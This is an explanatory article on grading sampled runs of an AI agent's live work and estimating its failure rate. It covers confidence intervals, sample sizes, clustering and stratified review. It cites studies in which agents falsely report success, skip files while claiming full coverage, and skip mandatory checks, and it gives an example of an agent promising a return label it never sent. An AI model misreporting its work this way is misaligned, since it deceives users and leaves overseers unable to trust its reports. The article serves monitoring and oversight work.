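# Grading samples of an AI agent's live work with human reviewers and model judges

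## What it means to grade a sample of an agent's live work

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools. It receives a request, looks up information, acts on what it finds, and repeats these steps until it reports back. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and handle paperwork, and many release a new agent to a few users first, then to more as their confidence grows. That confidence should rest on knowing how often the agent's work is wrong. One way to find out is to take a sample of the tasks the agent has carried out for real users, check each against written criteria (a *rubric*), and estimate the overall failure rate from the share of the sample that fails.

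A *run* is one complete task, from the request to the end, including every tool call and its result. A *trace* is the stored record of a run, and *live traffic* means the runs an agent carries out for real users, not tests. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) calls a run a "trial", while LangChain's *LLM observability & monitoring* (2026) uses "run" for a single step.

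### Runs that fail without an error

Ordinary software usually leaves a mark when it breaks: a crash, a timeout, an error code. An agent can go wrong with none of these. Suppose a customer of an online shop has bought a kettle for $38 and a toaster for $64, and the kettle arrives broken. The trace of the agent's run might look like this:

| Step | Agent's action | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the request: refund for a broken kettle | Task opened |
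| 2 | Looks up the order | Success: kettle $38, toaster $64, both delivered |
| 3 | Opens the refund policy | Success: damaged goods need a photo before any refund |
| 4 | Issues a refund of $64 | Success: refund accepted |
| 5 | Writes that the refund is on its way and a return label is in the customer's inbox | Message delivered, task complete |

The agent refunded the price of the toaster, never asked for the photo, and promised a return label that no step had sent. A dashboard of response times and error counts would still look healthy because every call succeeded, and the customer, who is $26 better off, may not complain either. DigitalToday, retelling a CNBC story, reports that an IBM executive described a similar real case, in which a customer-service agent approved refunds against company policy without any technical defect.

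False claims of completion are the best-studied of the three faults. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs in which a program could compare the final state of the database with what the task required. In one example, an airline agent reports a $686 refund that the database has no record of. Among failed runs, 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks ended with a false claim of success, compared with 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently. Across the three domains, 616 runs ended with such a claim, about 6% of the total.

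More recent models also overclaim. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review, all small enough for the model to take in at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as touching it. Of those runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report that either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

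Skipped checks are harder to weigh. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right end state but breaks a mandatory rule on the way. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 traces with a perfect outcome score (83%) contained at least one breach of procedure. That rate is less alarming because the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and one frequent breach was merely writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. A skipped identity check is more serious, and the rubric has to separate the two kinds of breach.

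Automated monitoring can miss such faults for a long time. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone noticed, despite 4,286 automated tests. In one of them, an error page got into the data the model was summarising, and the model turned it into a plausible analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face. People discovered about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output. Wu runs the system and counted only incidents that the automated indicators had missed, so the 70% doesn't measure how many faults human reading catches in general, but it does suggest that reading the output can find faults that automated monitoring misses.

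### Three kinds of grader

Most organisations cannot read every trace, and there are other ways to grade. Anthropic's guide distinguishes three kinds of grader.

Program checks, which Anthropic calls code-based graders, test a definite condition, such as whether a refund exists in the payments database or whether its amount equals the price of the returned item. They are fast and cheap, return the same answer every time, and can be applied to every run. But they cover only the conditions someone thought to write down. Anthropic's illustration for a refund agent includes a check that enforces a $100 ceiling, and the mistaken $64 kettle refund would pass that check. Strict checks can also fail a good run that reached the right result in a way nobody foresaw.

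A model judge is a language model that reads a trace and grades it against a rubric. It can assess qualities that are hard to check with a fixed rule, such as whether the agent explained a decision clearly or based its answer on the policy it had retrieved. A judge costs more to run than code and may grade the same trace differently if run twice. It also makes errors, which a team must measure against human grades before relying on it.

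Human reviewers are the slowest and most expensive graders. Anthropic treats expert judgment as the gold standard and uses it to calibrate model judges. The guide recommends using program checks where possible, models where the task needs flexibility, and people sparingly, for validation.

Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produced and warns against grading the exact sequence of its steps, because agents often find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. Taken literally, this advice would excuse the missing photo if the refund had been for the right amount. It is more sensible for a rubric to name the few steps that are required whatever the result, such as the identity check in Anthropic's own refund example, and leave the agent free otherwise.

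Both human and model graders need the right evidence. Anthropic separates the transcript from the *outcome*, which is the final state of the outside world. An agent may end by saying that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A reviewer who sees only the closing message would pass the kettle run.

### The failure rate and how a sample estimates it

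The quantity of interest is the *failure rate*: the share of runs that a qualified human, applying the rubric with full evidence, would grade as failed. Number the eligible runs from 1 to $N$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if such a reviewer would fail run $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets up the problem in nearly the same way. Each response has an expert label and a judge label, where 1 means failure. The goal is to estimate the average of the expert labels with help from the judge's cheap but noisy ones.

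A team has to decide beforehand which runs are eligible, including whether the rate covers runs that the customer abandoned halfway or runs by the team's own staff. If it changes this decision later, the rate can change even if the agent hasn't.

Take an invented company whose support agent carries out 50,000 runs a week. The kettle refund is one of its money-moving runs.

| Kind of run | Share of traffic | Runs a week | Failure rate | Failed runs a week |
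|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 45,000 | 2% | 900 |
| Money-moving | 8% | 4,000 | 8% | 320 |
| Account-closing | 2% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| All | 100% | 50,000 | 2.84% | 1,420 |

The company can have people review 600 runs a week, a little over 1% of traffic. It also has a model judge that flags 85% of the runs that truly failed (its *detection rate*) and 5% of the runs that were truly good (its *false alarm rate*). A real company would not know any of the failure rates in the table, but the example fixes them so that we can compare a method's answer with the truth.

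Suppose the company draws a random *sample* of 600 of the week's runs. If the reviewers fail 17 of them, the *estimate* of the failure rate is 17 divided by 600, or 2.8%, which happens to be almost exactly right. Another sample from the same week could easily have contained 13 failures or 22, for an estimate of 2.2% or 3.7%, even though the agent was the same.

A *confidence interval* expresses the uncertainty from random sampling as a range. For 17 failures in 600, a standard method (Wilson's) gives a 95% interval from about 1.8% to 4.5%, or between roughly 900 and 2,250 failed runs a week. The 95% means that if the company repeated the draw many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. Reviewing more runs narrows the interval but doesn't correct for reviewers who misread the rubric or a draw that wasn't random, because the interval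 accounts only for chance.

### Live traffic and prepared tasks

Most teams already test their agents on prepared tasks, but the results can't give the failure rate in live work because the mix of tasks is different. Suppose the support company writes a test set of 100 tasks, with 40 routine requests, 30 that move money and 30 that close accounts, since the risky cases deserve attention. Even if the agent fails each kind exactly as often as it does in live traffic, the expected result is 9.2 failures in 100, more than three times the true overall rate of 2.84%. The test set is still useful, but not for estimating the overall rate.

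Smyth and colleagues' 67.9% has the same limit, because it is a rate over five scenarios they designed. It is strong evidence that agents skip files and misreport it, but it doesn't measure how often any particular company's agent does so.

With a prepared task, the tester knows the right answer, can repeat the task after every change, can stage rare situations, and puts no customer at risk. Live runs seldom come with a reference answer, and by the time a reviewer finds a failure, a user has already encountered it. But live runs contain the requests people really make, in their real proportions. *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide from hamel.dev, recommends using tests before release to guard against known faults and monitoring live traffic to find failures and estimate how often they occur. Failures found in live traffic then become new test tasks.

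Fewer teams grade live work than test on prepared tasks. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a late-2025 survey with 1,340 responses, 52.4% of respondents reported running evaluations on test sets and 37.3% on live traffic. Among those with agents in production, 44.8% reported evaluating live traffic. 89% of respondents had tools for observing what their agents did, so many organisations were storing records that nobody graded. LangChain sells software for this kind of evaluation, and the respondents were volunteers, nearly two-thirds of them from technology companies. The live evaluation figures also include any automatic scoring of real runs, so the share of teams that draw a random sample and compute a failure rate is probably lower.

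The academic survey *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 74% of teams with deployed agents relied on human evaluation and 52% on model judges, compared with 59.8% and 53.3% in LangChain's survey. Only 31 teams answered that question in the academic survey, so its percentages have wide margins of error and are only a partial check on LangChain's.

### Estimating a rate and searching for new failures

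Teams read traces to estimate the failure rate or to discover kinds of failure nobody has thought of, and these purposes call for different samples. Estimating the failure rate requires every eligible run to have a known chance of selection, which is simplest to arrange by sampling at random. Reviewers looking for new kinds of failure do better to read runs where trouble is likely, such as very long runs and those with complaints or repeated attempts at the same step.

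Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used separate samples to classify false reports and to estimate how often they occur. For the classification, they collected conversations in which a developer had challenged a coding agent's claim about its work and the agent had then admitted the fault. They sorted 339 such claims into eleven types, the largest of which was overstated success. Every case in this collection contains a fault, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate. For the rate, they drew 500 sessions at random, took one work report from each session that had one, and annotated the 435 reports within the study's scope. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, with a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 42%. Because each session contributed at most one report, a long session with many reports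 counted no more than a short one, which affects what the percentage measures.

A random sample is a poor way to find rare new faults. If a new fault affects 10 of the support agent's 50,000 weekly runs, 600 random reviews have about one chance in nine of including any of them. Targeted reading would find the fault sooner if some signal indicated which runs to read. For faults with no known signal, hamel.dev recommends keeping some random traces in every batch. Similarly, some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed send experts the runs on which the judge has low confidence, plus a random share of the high-confidence runs.

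The support company can therefore divide its 600 reviews between the two purposes, as long as it records why it picked each run. If 300 randomly chosen runs include 9 failures and 300 runs with complaints include 120, the estimated failure rate is 3%, based on the random runs alone. Pooling the two groups would give 21.5%, which mostly reflects how many complaints the reviewers chose to read.

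## Drawing a random sample and deciding its size

### The list of eligible runs

To pick runs at random, the support company first needs a list of the runs it could pick, which statisticians call a *sampling frame*. The list should hold each run exactly once, because a run listed twice is twice as likely to be picked and a missing run can't be picked at all. A script can then give every row a random number, sort by that number and send the first 600 rows to the reviewers. Reading the first 600 runs of Monday morning would be easier, but it would only show how the agent performed that morning.

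In practice, the list a sample is drawn from nearly always leaves something out. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI to forecast and then measure how often its models misbehave. They used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they left out employees, Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, and traffic from the API and the coding agent Codex. They also dropped every conversation with a file attached, because their pipeline couldn't process attachments. They acknowledge that their rates best represent this filtered traffic, so a bank that uses ChatGPT Enterprise can't assume the same rates apply to its own conversations.

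Excluding runs biases the estimated failure rate when the excluded runs fail at a different rate from the rest. Suppose 5,000 of the support agent's 50,000 weekly runs include an attachment, usually a photo of damaged goods, and the agent fails 8% of them, or 400. If the company's review tool can't display attachments and drops these runs, the other 45,000 contain 1,020 failures, a rate of 2.27% instead of the 2.84% for all runs. Reviewing more of the remaining runs would only bring the estimate closer to 2.27%. If the company knows nothing about the dropped runs, the rate for all its traffic could be anywhere from 2.0% (none of them failed) to 12.0% (all of them did), before any allowance for sampling error. Neither extreme is likely, but opening a few dozen of the attachment runs by hand would narrow that range far more than another thousand reviews from the main list.

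The company can't review some runs because the user has opted out or an enterprise contract forbids it. The honest course is to count those runs and report the rate only for the rest, as in "2.3% of runs without attachments, which make up 90% of traffic".

Unfinished runs are easier to overlook. If the company draws its list on Sunday night, a refund still waiting for the customer's photo won't be on it. If next week's list covers only runs that started next week, nobody will ever grade that refund. Slow runs may well be the ones that had problems. Assigning each run to the week it ended solves most of this, because it puts every finished run on exactly one list. The company can count runs that never end as ended after a time limit, say 14 days.

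### An interval for the failure rate

Once the reviewers have graded the sample, the usual textbook interval for a proportion, the *Wald interval*, is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate and $n$ the number of graded runs. The square root is the *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. For 17 failures in 600 this gives 1.5% to 4.2%. The weakness is that the margin of error depends on the observed rate, so a sample that happens to contain few failures produces an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. With no failures at all the interval has zero width, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out.

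Wilson's interval avoids this by computing the standard error from the candidate true rate $p$. It contains every $p$ for which the observed rate is no more than 1.96 standard errors away:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides and solving for $p$, with $z = 1.96$, gives the two ends:

$$\frac{n\hat p + \tfrac12 z^2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\tfrac14 z^2}}{n+z^2}.$$

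For 17 failures in 600, the centre is 18.92 / 603.84, or 3.13%, and the margin is 1.36 points, so the interval runs from 1.8% to 4.5%. Because $z^2$ is about 4, the formula works roughly as if the reviewers had graded four more runs and failed two of them, which puts the centre a little above the observed 2.8% (Anglin, 2026, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*). The Agresti–Coull interval, which Anglin prefers for its simplicity, adds those four runs explicitly, then applies the Wald formula, and also gives 1.8% to 4.5% here.

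The choice of interval method matters most in small samples. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (September 2026), Arawjo tested many kinds of interval for evalstats, a free Python package that picks a statistical method to suit the data. Arawjo simulated samples of 15 to 100 pass/fail grades, with true pass rates from 2% to 98%, and recorded how often each nominal 95% interval contained the true rate (its *coverage*).

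| Interval | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst setting | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points |

The bootstrap, a popular method, repeatedly redraws a sample from the observed grades and measures how much the estimate varies. It fails for much the same reason as Wald, because a sample with no failures can only produce redraws with no failures. Even at 100 items, both methods' intervals contained the true value only about 91% of the time. Arawjo therefore advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items and uses Wilson for pass/fail data at every sample size. Clopper–Pearson is the cautious option, since its coverage never falls below 95%, but its intervals are wider.

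The difference was similar but smaller in samples from real benchmark results, where Wilson intervals covered the true value 95.8% of the time and Wald intervals 90.6%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval. In their simulations with 100 items, the nominal 95% Wald interval covered the true value 92.5% of the time.

The choice between Wald and Wilson intervals matters less as the sample contains more failures, so the sample size at which it stops mattering depends on the failure rate. At the support agent's true rate of 2.84%, 60 random reviews have an 18% chance of containing no failures, and the Wald interval covers the true rate only about 82% of the time. With 600 reviews, the calculated coverage is 94.0% for Wald and 95.2% for Wilson. Either would be adequate for the company at that size, but Wilson takes no extra work and still works when someone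 splits the 600 reviews by product or language.

### How many runs to grade

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) observes that evaluators have no widely adopted method for deciding how many items need human review. A tempting rule is to review a fixed share of traffic, such as 1%. Consider three companies whose agents all fail about 2.84% of the time:

| Runs a week | 1% of traffic | Failures found, typically | 95% Wilson interval |
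|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 1 | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 14 | 1.7% to 4.6% |
| 5,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,420 | 2.7% to 3.0% |

The small company learns almost nothing, and the large one gets far more precision than it probably needs. Both interval formulas use the sample size $n$ but not the amount of traffic. If all three companies graded 600 runs instead, each would get an interval close to 1.8% to 4.5%.

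Traffic volume does matter when the sample is a sizeable part of the list, because fewer runs are left ungraded. For a sample of $n$ runs from a list of $N$, a correction multiplies the uncertainty by $\sqrt{1 - n/N}$. For 600 runs out of 50,000 the factor is 0.994, which has a negligible effect. For 600 out of 5,000 it is 0.94. The correction can matter a good deal when the pool is small. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, predicted how much benchmark scores would vary between draws and found errors of 13% to 35% when the prediction left such corrections out, partly because some draws took 30 of only 40 available question templates. The correction applies only to the runs on the list, so a company that graded all 5,000 of last week's runs would know that week's rate exactly but still be unsure about next week's.

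A better starting point is the margin of error that the decision requires. For a margin of $d$ on either side, the number of grades is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2},$$

where $p$ is a guess at the failure rate. At 2.84%, a margin of one percentage point takes about 1,060 grades and a margin of half a point about 4,240. Halving the margin always costs about four times as many reviews, so the support company's 600 a week, with a margin of about 1.35 points, would need seven weeks to reach half a point, provided the agent stayed the same.

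Many teams begin by reading about a hundred traces closely to learn how their agent fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a first review of about that size but warns that it can't give a stable estimate of a low failure rate, which needs a separate sampling design. If 3 of 100 random runs fail, the confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, so this sample is only large enough to tell a decent agent from a terrible one.

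### When the reviewers find no failures

A company wants to know that serious failures, such as an agent closing the wrong customer's account, almost never happen. If reviewers grade $n$ random runs and find no such failures, how common could they still be?

If the true rate is $p$, the chance that all $n$ runs are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%, since at any higher rate a clean sample would be a surprise:

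$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = -2.996 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The result is called the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff use it when a trial finds no case of a particular side effect. Six hundred clean reviews rule out rates above 0.5%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000, or five weeks of the support company's review budget. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact version of the formula to safety tests of AI models and finds that ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 clean trials.

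The bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is that the true failure rate is above it. Wilson's two-sided interval for 0 failures in 600 has a slightly higher upper limit of 0.64%. "Clean" means the reviewers saw no failure, so the bound doesn't cover failures they can't recognise from the trace.

The rule also works for subgroups, using the subgroup's own $n$, but the upper bound can be high when the subgroup is small. A random sample of 600 contains about 12 account-closing runs. Even if all 12 were clean, the exact upper bound for that kind of run would be 22%, which is still compatible with the true rate of 20%. This is usually fixed by reviewing more of these runs than their share of traffic, then weighting the results so that the oversampling doesn't bias the overall rate.

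Planning for 3,000 reviews is also optimistic. An agent that fails 0.05% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 reviews without a failure. With one failure, the upper bound is about $4.7/n$, so a company that wants to allow for one failure should plan for roughly 4,700 reviews.

At rates much lower than this, a clean sample soon stops being useful evidence. Kaur considers how well a test with 520 prompts, the size of the public safety benchmark AdvBench, distinguishes a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A model with the higher rate would pass cleanly 59% of the time and one with the lower rate 77% of the time, so a clean result is only weak evidence for the lower rate. The test distinguishes 1% from 0.5% much better, because a model with the lower rate would be about 14 times as likely to pass cleanly.

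### Comparing two versions

Companies often care less about the rate itself than about whether a new version is worse than the old one. This takes many more grades, because both rates are uncertain. Bowyer and colleagues give the standard error of the difference between two independent samples. With $n$ grades for each version it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The usual test declares a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. The *power* of the test is its chance of doing so when the versions really do differ. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short about half the time, for a power of 50%. For 80%, the true gap has to be a further 0.84 standard errors wide, or 2.80 in all. Suppose the support company wants to notice if a new version raises the failure rate by half, from 2.84% to 4.26%. Setting the gap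 of 1.42 points equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,(0.0276 + 0.0408)}{0.0142^2} \approx 2{,}660.$$

That is about 2,700 human grades per version, or 5,400 in all, which is nine weeks of reviews. If the company instead split one week's 600 reviews evenly between the versions, its power would be about 15%, and a verdict of "no significant difference" would mean very little. The number depends heavily on the size of the change:

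| New version's failure rate | Change from 2.84% | Grades needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5.68% | twice as high | about 790 |
| 4.26% | half as high again | about 2,700 |
| 3.12% | a tenth higher | about 56,000 |

Detecting the smallest change would take more human grades than the agent has runs in a week. The company has to decide beforehand the smallest deterioration it can't tolerate and accept that it won't detect smaller ones this way. These figures also apply only to a single comparison at the end, so a team that checks every week and stops at the first significant difference needs a stricter test.

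Prepared tasks have an advantage here because both versions can attempt the same ones. Comparing the versions task by task cancels the differences in difficulty, which is why Arawjo prefers paired comparisons. A live request normally goes to only one version, so there is no second result to compare.

### Several runs from one customer

The formulas so far assume that graded runs are independent, but runs from the same customer often have similar results. An unusual contract or a badly formatted address may make the agent fail repeatedly for one customer, while another customer's simple requests always succeed. If reviewers have already read four runs from one customer, a fifth adds less information than a run from a different customer would.

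Let $r$ be the correlation between the grades of two runs from the same customer. At $r = 0$ the runs are unrelated, and at $r = 1$ a customer's runs all pass or all fail together. The total number of failures among $m$ runs from one customer then has a variance of $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single grade and the second term comes from the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs. Dividing by $m\sigma^2$, the variance for unrelated runs, gives the *design effect*:

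$$1 + (m-1)r.$$

With five runs per customer and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so 600 reviews give about as much information as 333 independent ones (600 / 1.8). Anglin puts this number into Wilson's formula. If 2.8% of the 600 runs failed, the confidence interval widens from 1.8%–4.5% to 1.5%–5.2%. A correlation of 0.2 is substantial. At the support agent's failure rate, it means that once one of a customer's runs has failed, another of that customer's runs has a 22% chance of failing.

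Whether to apply the correction depends on how the company drew its sample. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that researchers should adjust if they sampled groups first or assigned whole groups to a treatment, and that correlation within groups isn't by itself a reason to adjust. In one simulation, they drew about 100,000 units at random from a population of 10 million in 100 groups. The ordinary standard error was correct, and the adjusted one was 25 times as large.

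If the support company draws 600 runs at random from the full list, the ordinary interval is therefore correct for that week's failure rate. The company needs the adjustment if it first picks 120 customers and then reads five runs from each, which it might do so that reviewers have fewer accounts to learn. Picking customers with equal chances also gives light users too much weight unless the company corrects for it. The company also needs the adjustment if it wants to draw conclusions about future customers, because this week's customers are then a sample themselves.

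Teams are most likely to grade too few runs when comparing versions, because companies usually give a new version to whole customers. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the required sample size by the design effect. With five graded runs per customer and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the design effect is 1.8, which raises the requirement from 2,660 grades per version to about 4,800.

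Published correlations vary enormously:

- Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 between maths problems generated from the same template. Scores on 100 problems from 10 templates had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates, and 95% intervals that ignored the templates covered the truth only 51% of the time.
- For coding tasks from the same software repository, Qiu found only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories were worth about 26 tasks drawn at random.
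- *Resolution Diagnostics* compared nine pairs of similarly ranked models on a benchmark with about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within subjects was 0.001, yet the median design effect was 1.88 because the groups were so large, and for two of the pairs it was 6.7 and 31.5.
- In human votes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for correlation within prompts made practically no difference, since hardly any prompt occurred twice.

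None of these figures is about repeated runs by one customer of a live agent, so the 0.2 in the example is an assumption. A company should replace it with its own measurement, ideally from earlier weeks of reviews. A sample with only a few groups can't show how much groups differ. In Qiu's tests, resampling whole repositories gave nominal 95% intervals that covered the true value 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Widening the ordinary intervals instead, using a correlation estimated from earlier results, brought coverage back to 94% or 95%.

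## Reviewing risky tasks more often without distorting the overall rate

A random sample of 600 runs contains only about a dozen account closings, so the margin of error on their failure rate is about 23 percentage points. The company can get a more precise estimate by dividing its traffic into groups, called *strata*, and drawing a separate random sample from each. It can then review as large a share of the risky strata as it likes, provided it corrects for this when it computes the overall failure rate.

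### Choosing the strata

The company must define its strata by facts it knows before anyone grades a run, because it needs to count every run in each stratum, including those nobody will review. An agent's logs usually hold several such facts, including the tools it called, the amount of money at stake, whether the action can be undone, and the type of customer who made the request. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026), which presents GLIDE, a free Python library for combining human and automatic grades, also suggests stratifying by subject area and language.

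Irreversibility is a good first criterion for choosing which tasks to review more often, because irreversible actions are rare enough for a random sample to miss. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A random sample of 600 calls would include about five irreversible ones. Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the underlying data to check Claude's ratings. The figure also counts single calls, so the share of runs with an irreversible step may be quite different.

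Every run must belong to exactly one stratum. If a run both issues a refund and closes an account, a fixed rule has to assign it to one, and the riskier stratum is the natural choice. If an agent promises a refund but never issues one, it makes no payment call, so a rule based only on tool calls would classify the run as routine. The overall rate would still be right, because the run counts in either stratum, but money-moving runs would look safer than they are. Classifying runs by the customer's request as well as the tools used avoids this.

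### Weighting each stratum back to its share of traffic

Let $W_h$ be the share of traffic in stratum $h$ and $\hat p_h$ the failure rate among the runs reviewed there. The *stratified mean* estimates the overall failure rate as

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h .$$

Suppose the company splits its 600 reviews equally and each stratum happens to show exactly its true failure rate:

| Kind of run | Runs a week | Reviewed | Failed | Runs each review represents | Estimated failed runs |
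|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 45,000 | 200 | 4 | 225 | 900 |
| Money-moving | 4,000 | 200 | 16 | 20 | 320 |
| Account-closing | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| All | 50,000 | 600 | 60 | | 1,420 |

The correct overall failure rate is the stratified mean, 0.90 × 2% + 0.08 × 8% + 0.02 × 20%, or 2.84%. Dividing the 60 failures by the 600 reviews would give 10%.

The second-to-last column points to a more general method. If run $i$ had a chance $\pi_i$ of selection, it represents $1/\pi_i$ runs, and the estimate is

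$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $y_i$ is again 1 for a failed run. This is *inverse-probability weighting*. A failed run adds $1/\pi_i$ to the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly 1. With strata, the formula gives the same answer as the stratified mean, but it also works when every run has its own chance of selection.

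The company should store $\pi_i$ with each grade so that it can later break the same sample down in ways it hadn't planned. For example, to estimate the failure rate for German-speaking customers, it adds up the weights of their failed runs and divides by the total weight of all their reviewed runs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that works this way. The system draws one weighted sample a day to estimate what share of views went to content that broke a policy, and staff use the same sample to break that estimate down by country, age of content and part of the app.

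### Dividing 600 reviews among the strata

Weighting removes the bias however the company divides its reviews, but the division affects the precision. With $n_h$ reviews in stratum $h$, the variance of the stratified mean is

$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}, \qquad S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)},$$

where $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the grades in that stratum. One more review there lowers the variance by about $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$. If this gain were larger in one stratum than in another, the company could improve the estimate by moving a review across. At the best division the gain is therefore the same everywhere, which means that $W_hS_h/n_h$ is too:

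$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_k W_k S_k}.$$

This rule is called *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. For the support agent, $W_hS_h$ is 0.1260 for routine runs, 0.0217 for money-moving runs and 0.0080 for account closings, which gives 486, 84 and 31 reviews (601 rather than 600 because of rounding). Account closings fail ten times as often as routine runs, but the rule samples them only about three times as heavily, because when failures are rare, the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the failure rate.

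The table compares this with other ways to spend the 600 reviews. The margins are in percentage points at 95% confidence.

| Routine / money-moving / account-closing | Margin, overall rate | Margin, account-closing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample (about 540 / 48 / 12) | ±1.33 | ±23 |
| Neyman (486 / 84 / 31) | ±1.25 | ±14 |
| 400 / 100 / 100 | ±1.32 | ±7.8 |
| Equal thirds (200 / 200 / 200) | ±1.78 | ±5.5 |

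Neyman allocation is the best possible way to divide the reviews for estimating the overall rate, but the estimate is only as precise as one from 683 random reviews. The gain is small because routine runs account for 900 of the 1,420 failures despite their low failure rate, so the company can't take many reviews away from them.

Oversampling risky runs makes the estimate of their failure rate more precise, but often makes the overall estimate less precise. Splitting the reviews equally among the three strata gives an overall estimate no more precise than about 336 random reviews would. Each routine review represents 225 runs, so one more or one fewer routine failure moves the overall estimate by 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.17 in a simple random sample. But the equal split narrows the range for the account-closing failure rate to roughly 14% to 26%, compared with 6% to 34% under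 Neyman allocation.

A division of 400, 100 and 100, however, keeps the overall margin of error the same as in a simple random sample and cuts the margin for account closings to a third. I expect most companies to want something like this, unless they are about to decide whether the agent should close accounts at all.

Neyman allocation also depends on unknown failure rates, so the company has to use guesses from earlier weeks. Many wrong guesses do little harm. If the company guessed 1%, 20% and 50% for the three kinds of run, the overall margin would be ±1.29, still better than with a simple random sample. Wrongly assuming that a large stratum is nearly flawless does more harm. If the company guessed that routine runs fail only 0.1% of the time and got the other two rates right, it would give routine runs 294 reviews, and the margin would grow to ±1.48.

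### Complaints, falling sentiment and judge flags

The kind of run is a coarse guide to risk. Companies also have signals about individual runs, and they can use each signal to define a stratum or to raise a run's chance of selection.

Complaints are the most obvious signal of risk, but Anthropic's guide to agent evaluation describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe issues. Some Pinterest users don't report harmful content they were looking for. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the measured share of views that went to policy-violating content.

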